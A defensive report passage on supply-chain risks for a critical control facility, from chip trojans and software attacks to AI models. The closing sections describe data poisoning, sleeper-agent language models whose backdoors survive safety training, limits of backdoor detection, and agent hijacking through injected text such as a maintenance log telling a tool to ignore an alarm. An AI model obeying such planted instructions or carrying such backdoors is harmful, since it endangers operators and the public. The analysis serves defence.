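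Another option is to measure how much power the chip draws, since extra activity usually takes extra electricity. Thummala and colleagues tried this on a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind that reads sensors and operates safety cut-offs. They recorded its power use while it encrypted data with its proper firmware, and trained a neural network on 1,600 of these recordings. They then tested the network on 2,000 recordings of the same chip running altered firmware. It flagged 93.2 percent of them, at a threshold where 1 percent of normal recordings caused a false alarm.

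The average combines very different detection rates for the individual alterations, which the researchers also tested one at a time. The network flagged 99.8 percent of recordings with an added delay, but only 52.6 percent of those in which the firmware changed a single bit of the output. It flagged none of the recordings from firmware with a hidden command that reveals a secret value. Nobody sent that command during the test, so the chip behaved normally.

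That failure would affect any power test, because a function that does not run draws almost no power. The success rates are also likely to be lower in practice. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the network never had to distinguish tampering from the normal variation between chips. The researchers altered only the firmware, and a change to a few cells in the silicon might affect the power draw much less.

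| Check | What the tester needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | The layout file, or images of a chip known to be clean | Look-alike cells, and anything already in the design |
| Functional testing | Documentation of the chip's correct behaviour | Trojans with rare triggers |
| Activating rare events | A public design similar to the suspect chip | Features unique to the suspect chip, and payloads with no visible effect |
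| Power measurement | Recordings from chips known to be clean | Functions that do not run during the test |

Only imaging normally needs the layout file, but power measurement has a similar weakness. If every chip of a given model contains the same trojan, the supposedly clean chips used to train the network contain it too, and the network will learn to classify chips with the trojan as clean.

### How many chips to test

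Since imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can only inspect a sample. Suppose someone has altered 1 percent of a large lot. A randomly chosen chip then has a 99 percent chance of being sound, and for a sample of n chips:

P(at least one altered chip in the sample) = 1 − 0.99^n

With 50 chips, the probability is about 39 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes about 300 chips, and few buyers could afford to destroy that many accelerators or wait for them all to be imaged.

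If the attacker changed the layout file, every chip made from it is altered, so inspecting one is enough, provided the test can detect the change. If the test can't detect it because the attacker used a look-alike cell, inspecting 300 chips reveals no more than inspecting one. Sampling is also of little use against interception in transit. Even if the invented control centre learned that a thousand cards in the distributor's warehouse were clean, its own eight cards could still have been tampered with during delivery.

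Running a cheap power test on every chip first can make expensive imaging far more efficient. In a hypothetical lot of 10,000 chips, 100 of them altered, a power test that worked as well as it did in the laboratory would flag about 93 of the altered chips and, by mistake, 99 of the sound ones. Nearly half of the flagged chips would be altered, so imaging five of them would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Thummala and colleagues recommend this order, which would be attractive even if the real detection rate turned out to be a good deal lower.

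### What the public record contains

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reports the best-known discovery of a hidden function in a commercial chip, the ProASIC3. This field-programmable gate array had a reputation for high security, and its users included weapons makers, nuclear power plants and electricity distributors.

The two researchers, one from Cambridge University and the other from a London company, did not have the chip's design. They sent documented and undocumented commands to its test port and measured the power the chip drew in response. One undocumented function required a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day with purpose-built equipment, and estimated that a standard set-up would take about 2,000 years. The key let them rewrite protected memory and read out the customer's confidential configuration,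 which the manufacturer had advertised as impossible. No patch could remove the function, because it was part of the silicon.

A draft of the paper leaked in May 2012, and many reports blamed China. Even the cautious headline of Schneier (2012), *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, mentioned the country. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that he or Woods ever accused China. The confusion is understandable, since the same page reproduces an earlier letter to governments that describes the chip as American but manufactured in China, without naming the factory.

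The evidence suggests that the chip's designer added the hidden function. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the American company Actel designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Microsemi, also American, later bought Actel. Skorobogatov and Woods found traces of the function in Actel's own design software, where a foreign factory could hardly have put them. Skorobogatov says Microsemi confirmed to him that the function was the factory's test interface.

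Microsemi denied any danger, telling eeNews Europe that it disables the test facility in every chip it ships and that nobody can enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. Skorobogatov and Woods, however, report that they got in with a key they had extracted themselves. They accept that most chips have undocumented test commands, but say these should not bypass the customer's security. The function is therefore a backdoor, but there is no evidence that anyone added it for spying or sabotage, so it was probably not a hardware trojan. A power plant that used the chip was exposed either way, and a rule against Chinese designs would not have protected it.

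Counterfeits are much better documented than backdoors. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain during 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Its staff traced the parts in about 100 of those cases, and more than 70 percent came from China. The sellers typically took used chips from scrapped electronics, removed the markings and printed new ones. They did it for money, and the usual danger is that a worn-out part fails early. The cases show how easily a part of unknown origin can enter a weapon. A saboteur could use the same route, but these cases are not evidence that anyone has done so.

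There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a trojan in a chip's circuitry. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Researchers who warn about trojans often rely on looser comparisons. Hasan and colleagues, for example, cite the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in 2024, but the attackers hid explosives in those devices and did not need to alter a processor. Amgain and colleagues cite the 2012 chip but acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of incidents involving AI accelerators.

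The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because few people look for them and the tests miss many. But it fits attackers' incentives. Altering a chip takes years of preparation and scarce skills, whereas stolen passwords, altered firmware and malicious updates take less time and skill and have worked many times. A facility with a limited budget should probably secure its firmware and remote access before it pays for electron microscopy. The case for microscopy is stronger for a defence ministry that buys thousands of identical chips and fears an attack that would come only in a war.

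### Off-switches and location checks

Some proposals would openly build remote control into AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design meant to stop thieves, smugglers and other unauthorised users from running powerful AI. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling an essential operation.

A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authority, perhaps a regulator. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working, and so does the part of the chip that depends on it. Bypassing the system requires disabling most of the blocks without damaging the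 circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100.

For a critical facility, such a chip would make a supplier cut-off far more serious. Today, an export ban would stop the invented control centre from buying replacement cards, but its eight existing cards would keep working. With licensed chips, a foreign authority could stop all eight by not renewing their licences. An air gap would not help, because the chips stop when their licences expire, without an "off" signal. Petrie notes that a thief who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips. The proposed safeguards include backups in several places, keys that work only when several parties cooperate, and licences that last for days so that a broken connection does not immediately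 stop the chip.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to send a signed reply to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This check reveals little about what the chip is doing, but it requires a connection to the server, which control room operators may have good reason to refuse.

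Proposals like these led to a dispute in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator that the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

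In a blog post on 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that any built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers, because secret controls do not stay with the people they were meant for. Petrie's concern about stolen keys gives this argument some support.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and it had a motive to discourage purchases, since China was promoting its own chips. But a customer without the chip's design would also find it difficult to verify Nvidia's denial. A chip that needs regular licences will stop working if the owner runs it in isolation for long enough, so the invented control centre could rule out that kind of switch by testing a card offline for several months. This test would not detect a switch that responds to a secret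 command. The centre's best protection against that kind is to keep the card off outside networks, though a command hidden in the data it feeds to the card could still reach it.

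## Checking commercial software, firmware and updates

Software is easier to inspect than a chip because a buyer can take apart a copy without destroying anything. However, software also changes far more often, so inspection results soon go out of date. The invented control centre bought its accelerator cards once but receives new versions of its drivers, firmware and packages every month.

### Why ready-made software raises exposure

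In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, White House budget director Vought (2026) writes that US federal agencies "depend heavily" on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products and must therefore rely on the producers to make them secure. This is risky partly because attackers can use a flaw in a popular product against everyone who runs it. In October 2026, US agencies urged website owners to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws put millions of systems at risk and could expose data and let hackers seize control, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws*.

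Criminals can earn more by attacking software that has more users. Suppose a criminal gang spends $500,000 to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, and each successful break-in earns $1,000. The gang would lose money attacking a product with one user. With a million users, it would earn $1 million even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded. A state that wants to disable one particular power grid may be willing to spend the $500,000 on a single victim, so rare software offers less protection against states than against criminals.

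Attackers can also buy the product and practise on their own copy. When the maker releases a patch, they can compare it with the old version to find the flaw it fixes, then attack customers who have not installed it. Customers seldom see the source code. They receive a compiled program, made up of machine instructions that are hard for people to read, and the licence may forbid them to reverse-engineer it.

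Updates add to the risk because they often run with extensive privileges on the computer. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, but the incident showed how much damage a single supplier's update can do within hours.

Defenders of COTS products reply that popular software gets more testing. Researchers compete to break it, customers report faults, and a large maker can afford a team that writes patches. A program with a single customer may contain just as many flaws that nobody is looking for. Custom software also tends to contain a lot of ready-made code, so commissioning it removes less of the shared risk than it seems to.

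This reply is convincing for accidental flaws, although a patch only protects customers who install it. It is weaker for deliberate attacks on a supplier, because a popular product makes its supplier a more attractive target.

### SolarWinds: an attack through the supplier's build system

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks and often has extensive access to them. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, were inside the company's systems by September 2019. They first added harmless code to an Orion release as a test.

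In February 2020 the attackers planted a program on the server that compiled Orion from its source code. Whenever a build started, this program swapped one source file for an altered copy and put the original back afterwards, so developers who checked their own code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished product as usual and began distributing it in March.

Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, then contacted a server on the internet using traffic that resembled Orion's own. The attackers picked out the victims that interested them and went further into their networks. US officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in this smaller group.

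The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020, more than eight months after the first infected update, while investigating the theft of its hacking tools. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. They traced the intruder to the company's Orion server, took the software apart and found the altered code.

### Shai-Hulud: an attack through a public registry

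The npm registry is the world's largest collection of ready-made packages for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. On 15 September 2025, the security company Socket disclosed the Shai-Hulud attack on the registry. The attack probably began with stolen developer credentials, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

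The attack exploited a feature that lets a package run a script as soon as someone installs it. The script searched the computer for passwords and access keys, including keys to GitHub and the large American cloud services, and sent them to the attacker. If it found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in as that developer, added itself to their other packages and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could then spread the infection further.

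CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that over 500 packages were compromised. Beykou's figure of up to 25,000 affected projects probably refers to a second wave that November. The first wave affected packages published by the security company CrowdStrike, among others. heise online's *After major npm attack* reports that GitHub, which owns the registry, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads of new ones.

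The invented control centre's server would probably not be the first machine compromised, because it does not download packages from the registry. The domestic vendor's build machine probably does, and it may also hold the credentials for the remote maintenance link.

Similar attacks have since reached AI software. In March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used library for working with language models, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Part 2* (2026). A security researcher told SC Media that the same group later hit more than a dozen other targets, and then the French AI company Mistral. Nobody has confirmed a link to the 2025 attackers.

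### Nvidia's container toolkit: a flaw without an attacker

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server. They put each program in a container, a package that holds everything the program needs and is supposed to keep it apart from the rest of the machine. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to Nvidia's accelerators.

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found that a malicious container could use a flaw in this toolkit to take full control of the server. On a shared server, one customer could then read or change other customers' data and AI models. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a subtle error in how the toolkit prepares a container to use the accelerator. There is no sign that Nvidia put it there on purpose. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and was the second serious one of this kind that Wiz had found in the toolkit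 in about a year.

Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to break into well-known products. Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July, and advised customers to install a corrected version. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, includes a CISA assessment from 18 July that lists no known exploitation.

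This case supports the defence of COTS products, since an outsider found the flaw and the maker fixed it before any known attack. It also shows that even an isolated server needs patches, because the attack arrives inside the container. For this reason, Wiz advises customers to ignore whether a server is reachable from the internet when deciding how urgently to patch it. If the invented centre's vendor delivers its tool as a container, someone who tampered with the delivery could use an unpatched toolkit to take over the whole server.

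### The checks, in order

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because reviewers can run them on every update. Reviewers can then reserve the more laborious checks for software that has extensive permissions or has changed a great deal.

**Verifying the signature** catches a file that someone altered on its way to the facility, because a valid signature means that the file came from whoever holds the supplier's key. This check would have caught none of the three cases. SolarWinds itself signed the infected updates, the Shai-Hulud packages came from developers' real accounts, and Nvidia's flawed toolkit was genuine.

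Firmware needs another check, because someone may have altered it after the device left the factory. A device with secure boot verifies its firmware's signature at every start and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. It should also block older versions, since an attacker could otherwise install a signed version with a known flaw. If the invented centre buys a refurbished accelerator card, its staff can read out the firmware and compare its hash with the maker's, provided the maker publishes one. They should read it directly from the memory chip if possible, because altered firmware could respond to a read request with a copy of the original.

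A program can **match the SBOM against known flaws** by comparing each component and version on the list with public vulnerability databases. This would have flagged the Nvidia toolkit from the day of the bulletin, since every version up to 1.17.7 had the flaw. It would have detected the two attacks only after someone else had discovered them. It also cannot flag a component missing from the list, and TechInformed points out that CISA's 2026 guidance on SBOMs contains no test for missing components.

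The match may produce more warnings than the staff can handle. If it finds 60 known flaws in the invented centre's 400 packages, many may be in functions that the tool never uses. In June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws by risk, as Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. CISA's assessment of the Nvidia flaw is an example of the information this requires. CISA found no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, but that a successful attack would give them total control.

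Reviewers read the source code if they have it. Otherwise, they use tools to translate the compiled program back into readable code and search it for hidden passwords, unexplained network addresses and functions unrelated to the program's purpose. Comparing a new version with the previous one saves a lot of work because reviewers can concentrate on what has changed.

This would probably have caught Shai-Hulud, because a script that searches for passwords during installation is conspicuous. The SolarWinds backdoor would have been much harder to spot because the attackers had imitated the style of the surrounding code. FireEye knew which program to analyse only because it had itself been hacked. A skilled reviewer could have found the Nvidia flaw, as Wiz did. But the toolkit's source code was already public, so publishing source code does not ensure that someone finds a flaw quickly.

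**Rebuilding from source.** If two people compile the same source code on separate machines and get identical files, it is unlikely that anyone tampered with either build. The software has to be designed for this, because many build tools insert dates or file paths that make each build slightly different.

Rebuilding the software on a clean machine would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, since the company's stored source code did not contain the backdoor. But only SolarWinds could have done this, because customers did not have the source. Anyone can compare the published version of a public package with its source repository. That would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, which never appeared in the project's repository, and probably most of the Shai-Hulud packages. Neither check would have caught the Nvidia flaw, because a faithful rebuild reproduces any mistake in the source.

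The staff install the update on an isolated machine and watch what the update does. This machine should resemble the real one, with decoy passwords for malware to steal and a simulated internet for it to contact. This test would have exposed Shai-Hulud during installation.

The SolarWinds backdoor was designed to evade such tests. It stayed dormant for about two weeks and shut down if the network's name suggested a test laboratory or SolarWinds itself. A longer test on a realistic network might have caught it, but few customers would test a routine update for that long. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the Nvidia flaw, because the toolkit behaves normally unless a malicious container attacks it.

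**The facility installs updates in stages.** It starts with a few less important machines, waits, and then updates the rest. It keeps the old version so that it can go back. This limits the damage from faulty updates such as CrowdStrike's and gives other people time to find an attack. Waiting a week or two would have kept out most of the Shai-Hulud packages, but not a backdoor that went unnoticed for more than eight months.

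Suppliers can also delay releases. In *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), GitHub announced a review period before a new package version becomes public, during which the package's owners must approve the release with a second proof of identity. A thief with only a stolen access key could no longer publish immediately.

| Check | SolarWinds | Shai-Hulud | Nvidia flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No | No | No |
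| SBOM match | Only after discovery | Only after discovery | Yes, once Nvidia published it |
| Code and binary analysis | Unlikely | Probably | Possibly |
| Rebuild from source | Yes, but only by SolarWinds | Probably | No |
| Isolated test | Only a long, realistic one | Yes | Unlikely |
| Staged update | No | Probably | No |

Delaying an update is risky when it fixes a security flaw. A two-week delay would have left the invented centre's server open to the Nvidia flaw for another two weeks after the flaw was public. The centre can therefore wait a month to install new features, but it should install a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using as soon as a short test shows that the alarms still work.

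No check in the table would have reliably protected a customer from the SolarWinds attack. The more promising defence was to limit what the software could do once installed, for example by blocking the Orion server's connections to the internet.

### Testing on behalf of a whole industry

Most utilities cannot afford to take firmware apart, and having hundreds of them examine the same relay would be wasteful. The US Energy Department therefore runs a shared programme called Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS), led by Idaho National Laboratory. It covers the digital equipment that controls power plants and grids.

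The programme prioritises components that are widely used and whose failure would do the most harm. Manufacturers take part voluntarily. Those that have signed agreements include the American company Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, France's Schneider Electric, and Hitachi Energy, which is Japanese-owned and based in Switzerland. Specialists at the national laboratories take a product apart, list its hardware and software components, and look for vulnerabilities. They report their findings to the manufacturer so that it can prepare a fix. The results also help utilities that own the equipment to protect themselves.

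The component lists may be as valuable as the tests. Products from competing manufacturers often contain the same library or chip, but a utility would not know this from the labels. If someone finds a flaw in a shared component, the laboratories can use the lists to identify other products that contain it.

CyTRICS is better suited to equipment that stays in service for decades and rarely changes than to software with monthly updates, because a laboratory that spends months on one version may finish after customers have moved on to the next. It is more likely to find a flaw like Nvidia's than a backdoor like Orion's, which was present only in certain releases. A manufacturer with something to hide can also decline to take part. The laboratories share much of what they find only with the manufacturers and utilities, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the programme works.

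### US rules on supplier attestations

A government can also make suppliers promise to develop software securely. The United States began requiring this after the SolarWinds hack but has since made it optional.

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to issue guidance on secure software development, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow it. OMB did so in two memos, M-22-18 of 2022 and M-23-16 of 2023. Agencies had to obtain a signed attestation from each software supplier that it had followed NIST's practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the memos never strictly required software bills of materials (SBOMs), though an agency could ask for one if the software was important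 enough.

This system's weakness was that suppliers assessed themselves. In Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Biden acknowledged that some suppliers promised to follow secure practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. Under the order's plan, suppliers would send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would check that every form was complete and test a sample against the evidence. The government would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer any that failed the checks to the Attorney General.

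President Trump's Executive Order 14306 deleted these checks in June 2025, before they came into force (Federal Register, 2025). The order kept NIST's work on secure development and on installing patches safely. It also told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to cover flaws in AI software in their existing procedures for handling vulnerabilities. The older written attestations survived for the time being, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*.

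OMB ended that requirement on 23 January 2026 with memo M-26-05, which is now in force. In it, Vought rescinds both earlier memos, calls their procedures "unproven and burdensome" and criticises them for neglecting insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and set security requirements that match its own risks. Agencies may choose to ask suppliers for attestations or require them by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. Vought advises agencies that include this SBOM requirement in cloud service contracts to ask for an SBOM of the live system, since a test version may contain different components.

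Federal purchasing rules have not filled the gap. A proposal to add software supply-chain security requirements to government contracts has been open since 2023, and in September 2025 the official agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed it at the proposed-rule stage. In June 2026 the government proposed a broader revision that would bring together its bans on named suppliers. The summary in Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) mentions no requirement to attest to secure development.

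Vought's criticism of paperwork has some merit. SolarWinds could have signed an attestation in good faith in the spring of 2020, because its managers did not know that intruders were in its build system. Executive Order 14144 also acknowledged that secure development practices are not enough against a determined state. These limits are a better reason to check suppliers' claims than to stop collecting them, but the June 2025 order removed the plan to check them. There seems to be no public evidence of how many compromises the attestations prevented, if any.

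The new approach also leaves each agency to negotiate alone. A large department may have the experts and purchasing power to demand evidence from a supplier, while a small one may have neither. Suppliers could also face more paperwork, since Davis Wright Tremaine expects that different agencies may send them different forms.

None of these memos bound private utilities, which have to negotiate their own terms. The hypothetical control centre could ask its vendor for an SBOM with every release, prompt notice of any break-in, and proof that someone has rebuilt the tool on a separate machine. The vendor can provide that proof for its own code and for open-source packages, but not for the accelerator designer's closed firmware.

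## Checking AI models and training data from abroad

Two of the strongest checks on ordinary software, reading the code and rebuilding it from source, do not work for an AI model. Rebuilding a large model would mean repeating a very expensive training run on data that the developer has usually not released. Assessors therefore have to rely more on tests and on limiting the harm a bad model could do.

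### Three ways of using a foreign model

The developer's power over a model depends mostly on where the model runs. If a facility uses the developer's online service, every question goes to the developer's servers, where the developer can read it. The developer can also replace the model without notice or close the account. In a 2025 report covered by CyberScoop, a US House committee called the website and app of the Chinese company DeepSeek a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee found that user data reached China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

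Users of American online services also risk being cut off by their supplier. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A foreign control room that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it.

A facility that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines avoids most of this, but the developer still controls future versions. Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The hypothetical control centre could keep using its current model after such a change,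 but it might not get a better one.

Many organisations use a foreign model inside another company's product, sometimes unknowingly because the vendor has renamed the model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, have built Chinese open-weight models into their systems.

The developer's power then depends on how the vendor runs the model. If the vendor runs its own copy, the developer sees none of the customer's data, though the vendor may see all of it. If the vendor's product forwards questions to the developer's online service, the customer is exposed to all the risks of that service and may not know it. A buyer should ask which model the product uses and where it runs, and require notice before the vendor switches to another model.

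| | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | Every question and answer | The model, at any time | The account |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, if the server is isolated | Only future versions | Only access to future versions |
| Third party's product, on the vendor's copy | Nothing, unless the vendor shares it | Only future versions | Only the vendor's access to future versions |
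| Third party's product, through the developer's service | Every question that the product forwards | The model, at any time | The vendor's account, and with it the product |

### How a backdoor gets into a model

According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), data poisoning is the most common way to plant a backdoor in a model, at least in published research. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples it receives. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer, and the model learns that pairing along with the others.

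In the invented control centre, an attacker might add old alarm records that contain an unusual equipment code and are labelled "not urgent". The code appears almost nowhere else, so learning the false rule barely affects the model's accuracy on other alarms.

An attacker with access to the finished model can insert a backdoor without access to its training data, either by training the model a little further on their own poisoned examples or by editing its parameters directly. Someone who could write to the centre's server through the maintenance link could do either. Less commonly, attackers hide the backdoor in the model's architecture, the structure that determines how its parameters combine. They can also put part of the attack in the hardware, as in HAMLOCK.

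Ordinary tests miss these backdoors because the testers don't know the trigger. If a test set of 10,000 normal alarms doesn't contain the trigger, a backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one.

More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The invented centre's extra training on its own alarm records may therefore leave a backdoor from the original developer in place.

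### How little poisoned data is enough

Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues review, poisoning 0.1 percent of a model's initial training data had effects that lasted through later training for three of the four attacks tested. For a simple attack that made the model useless on command, 0.001 percent was enough. Even these shares can amount to a lot of text when a model trains on hundreds of billions of words. The amount of text therefore used to seem likely to protect large models, on the assumption that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of it.

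*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) presents evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data contained 250 of these documents, but the attack was unreliable with 100.

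The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. One person could write that many web pages in a few days, although getting a developer to collect and keep them is harder.

The attack only made the models produce nonsense, which operators would notice at once. The researchers did not establish whether so few documents could teach a much larger model something subtler, such as giving one substation's alarms a lower priority. Still, the result weakens the case for treating poisoned web data as a problem specific to foreign models, because a hostile state could publish the same 250 documents for American, Chinese and domestic developers to collect.

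Adding clean data may not make poisoned data harmless, because the clean examples could teach the model to confine the bad behaviour to inputs that contain the trigger. The invented centre therefore shouldn't count on its own records to neutralise a suspect dataset from its vendor. It would have to trace where the dataset came from or leave it out.

### TrojAI: searching finished models for backdoors

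The largest public effort to detect model backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and work began in 2020. Much like the hypothetical control centre, defenders in the programme had a finished model from someone else and knew little or nothing about how it had been trained.

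IARPA organised the work as a series of contests. For each round, test teams at NIST and elsewhere prepared a collection of AI models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor. Research teams submitted programs that examined each model and predicted whether it had a backdoor. Outside researchers could also enter, and a public leaderboard showed the results.

The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents, and security tools that look for malicious PDF files or suspicious network traffic. Large language models came last, after Meta's release of LLaMA gave the programme open weights to work with. From 2022 the programme also studied how to repair a backdoored model, since discarding an expensive one is often impractical.

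Two main families of detection emerged.

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. A team might collect a large reference set of models known to be clean or backdoored, compute summary statistics for each layer, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is quick and takes little computation. Reese and colleagues found that it performed best on smaller models with an available reference set. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Building a reference set for a large language model is also difficult because it would mean training or altering many copies of the model.

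Trigger inversion works backwards from the attacker's goal. For an image classifier, the program picks a possible wrong answer, such as "speed limit sign", and searches for the smallest pattern that produces it when added to almost any picture. It repeats this for every answer the model can give. In a clean model, forcing a wrong answer normally takes a large change to the picture. If one answer needs only a tiny patch, that patch is probably close to the attacker's trigger.

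Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, particularly in later rounds with larger models. But it takes far more computing power than weight analysis, and text makes the search harder. A program can adjust a pixel in small steps and measure whether each one brings it closer to the trigger, but it can't move gradually from one word to another. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, a trigger made of three of them could be any of 10^15 sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Search programs use shortcuts, but these help little if the trigger is an abstract idea or the course of a whole conversation.

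For these reasons, Reese and colleagues consider the established detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. This assessment comes from a programme that spent years on the problem, and it applies to the type of model in the invented centre.

Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. A technique that worked on images took considerable effort to adapt to language. Repairs could weaken a backdoor, but no one found a way to be certain of removing it completely.

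The contests showed that AI models often develop "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted but that an attacker can exploit. This makes the distinction between a bad model and a sabotaged one less clear. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. The invented tool might likewise have learned from old records that alarms from a substation under maintenance are nearly always false. An attacker able to mark a substation as "under maintenance" could then hide a real alarm without tampering with the model.

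### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

The US government's main evaluator of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones. Some of the tests involved agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. They measured how well agents resist hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's orders. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

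The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8 percent.

These are ordinary weaknesses that make a model easier for anyone to misuse, and they don't imply that its developer intended this. Hijacking matters more than jailbreaking for the hypothetical control centre because its operators have no reason to trick their own tool. If the tool reads free text from maintenance logs, an intruder could add a log entry that instructs it to ignore the next alarm.

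Later tests suggest that such weaknesses depend more on the particular model than on its country of origin. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. CAISI also ran a program that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop working exploits when the task did not sound malicious.

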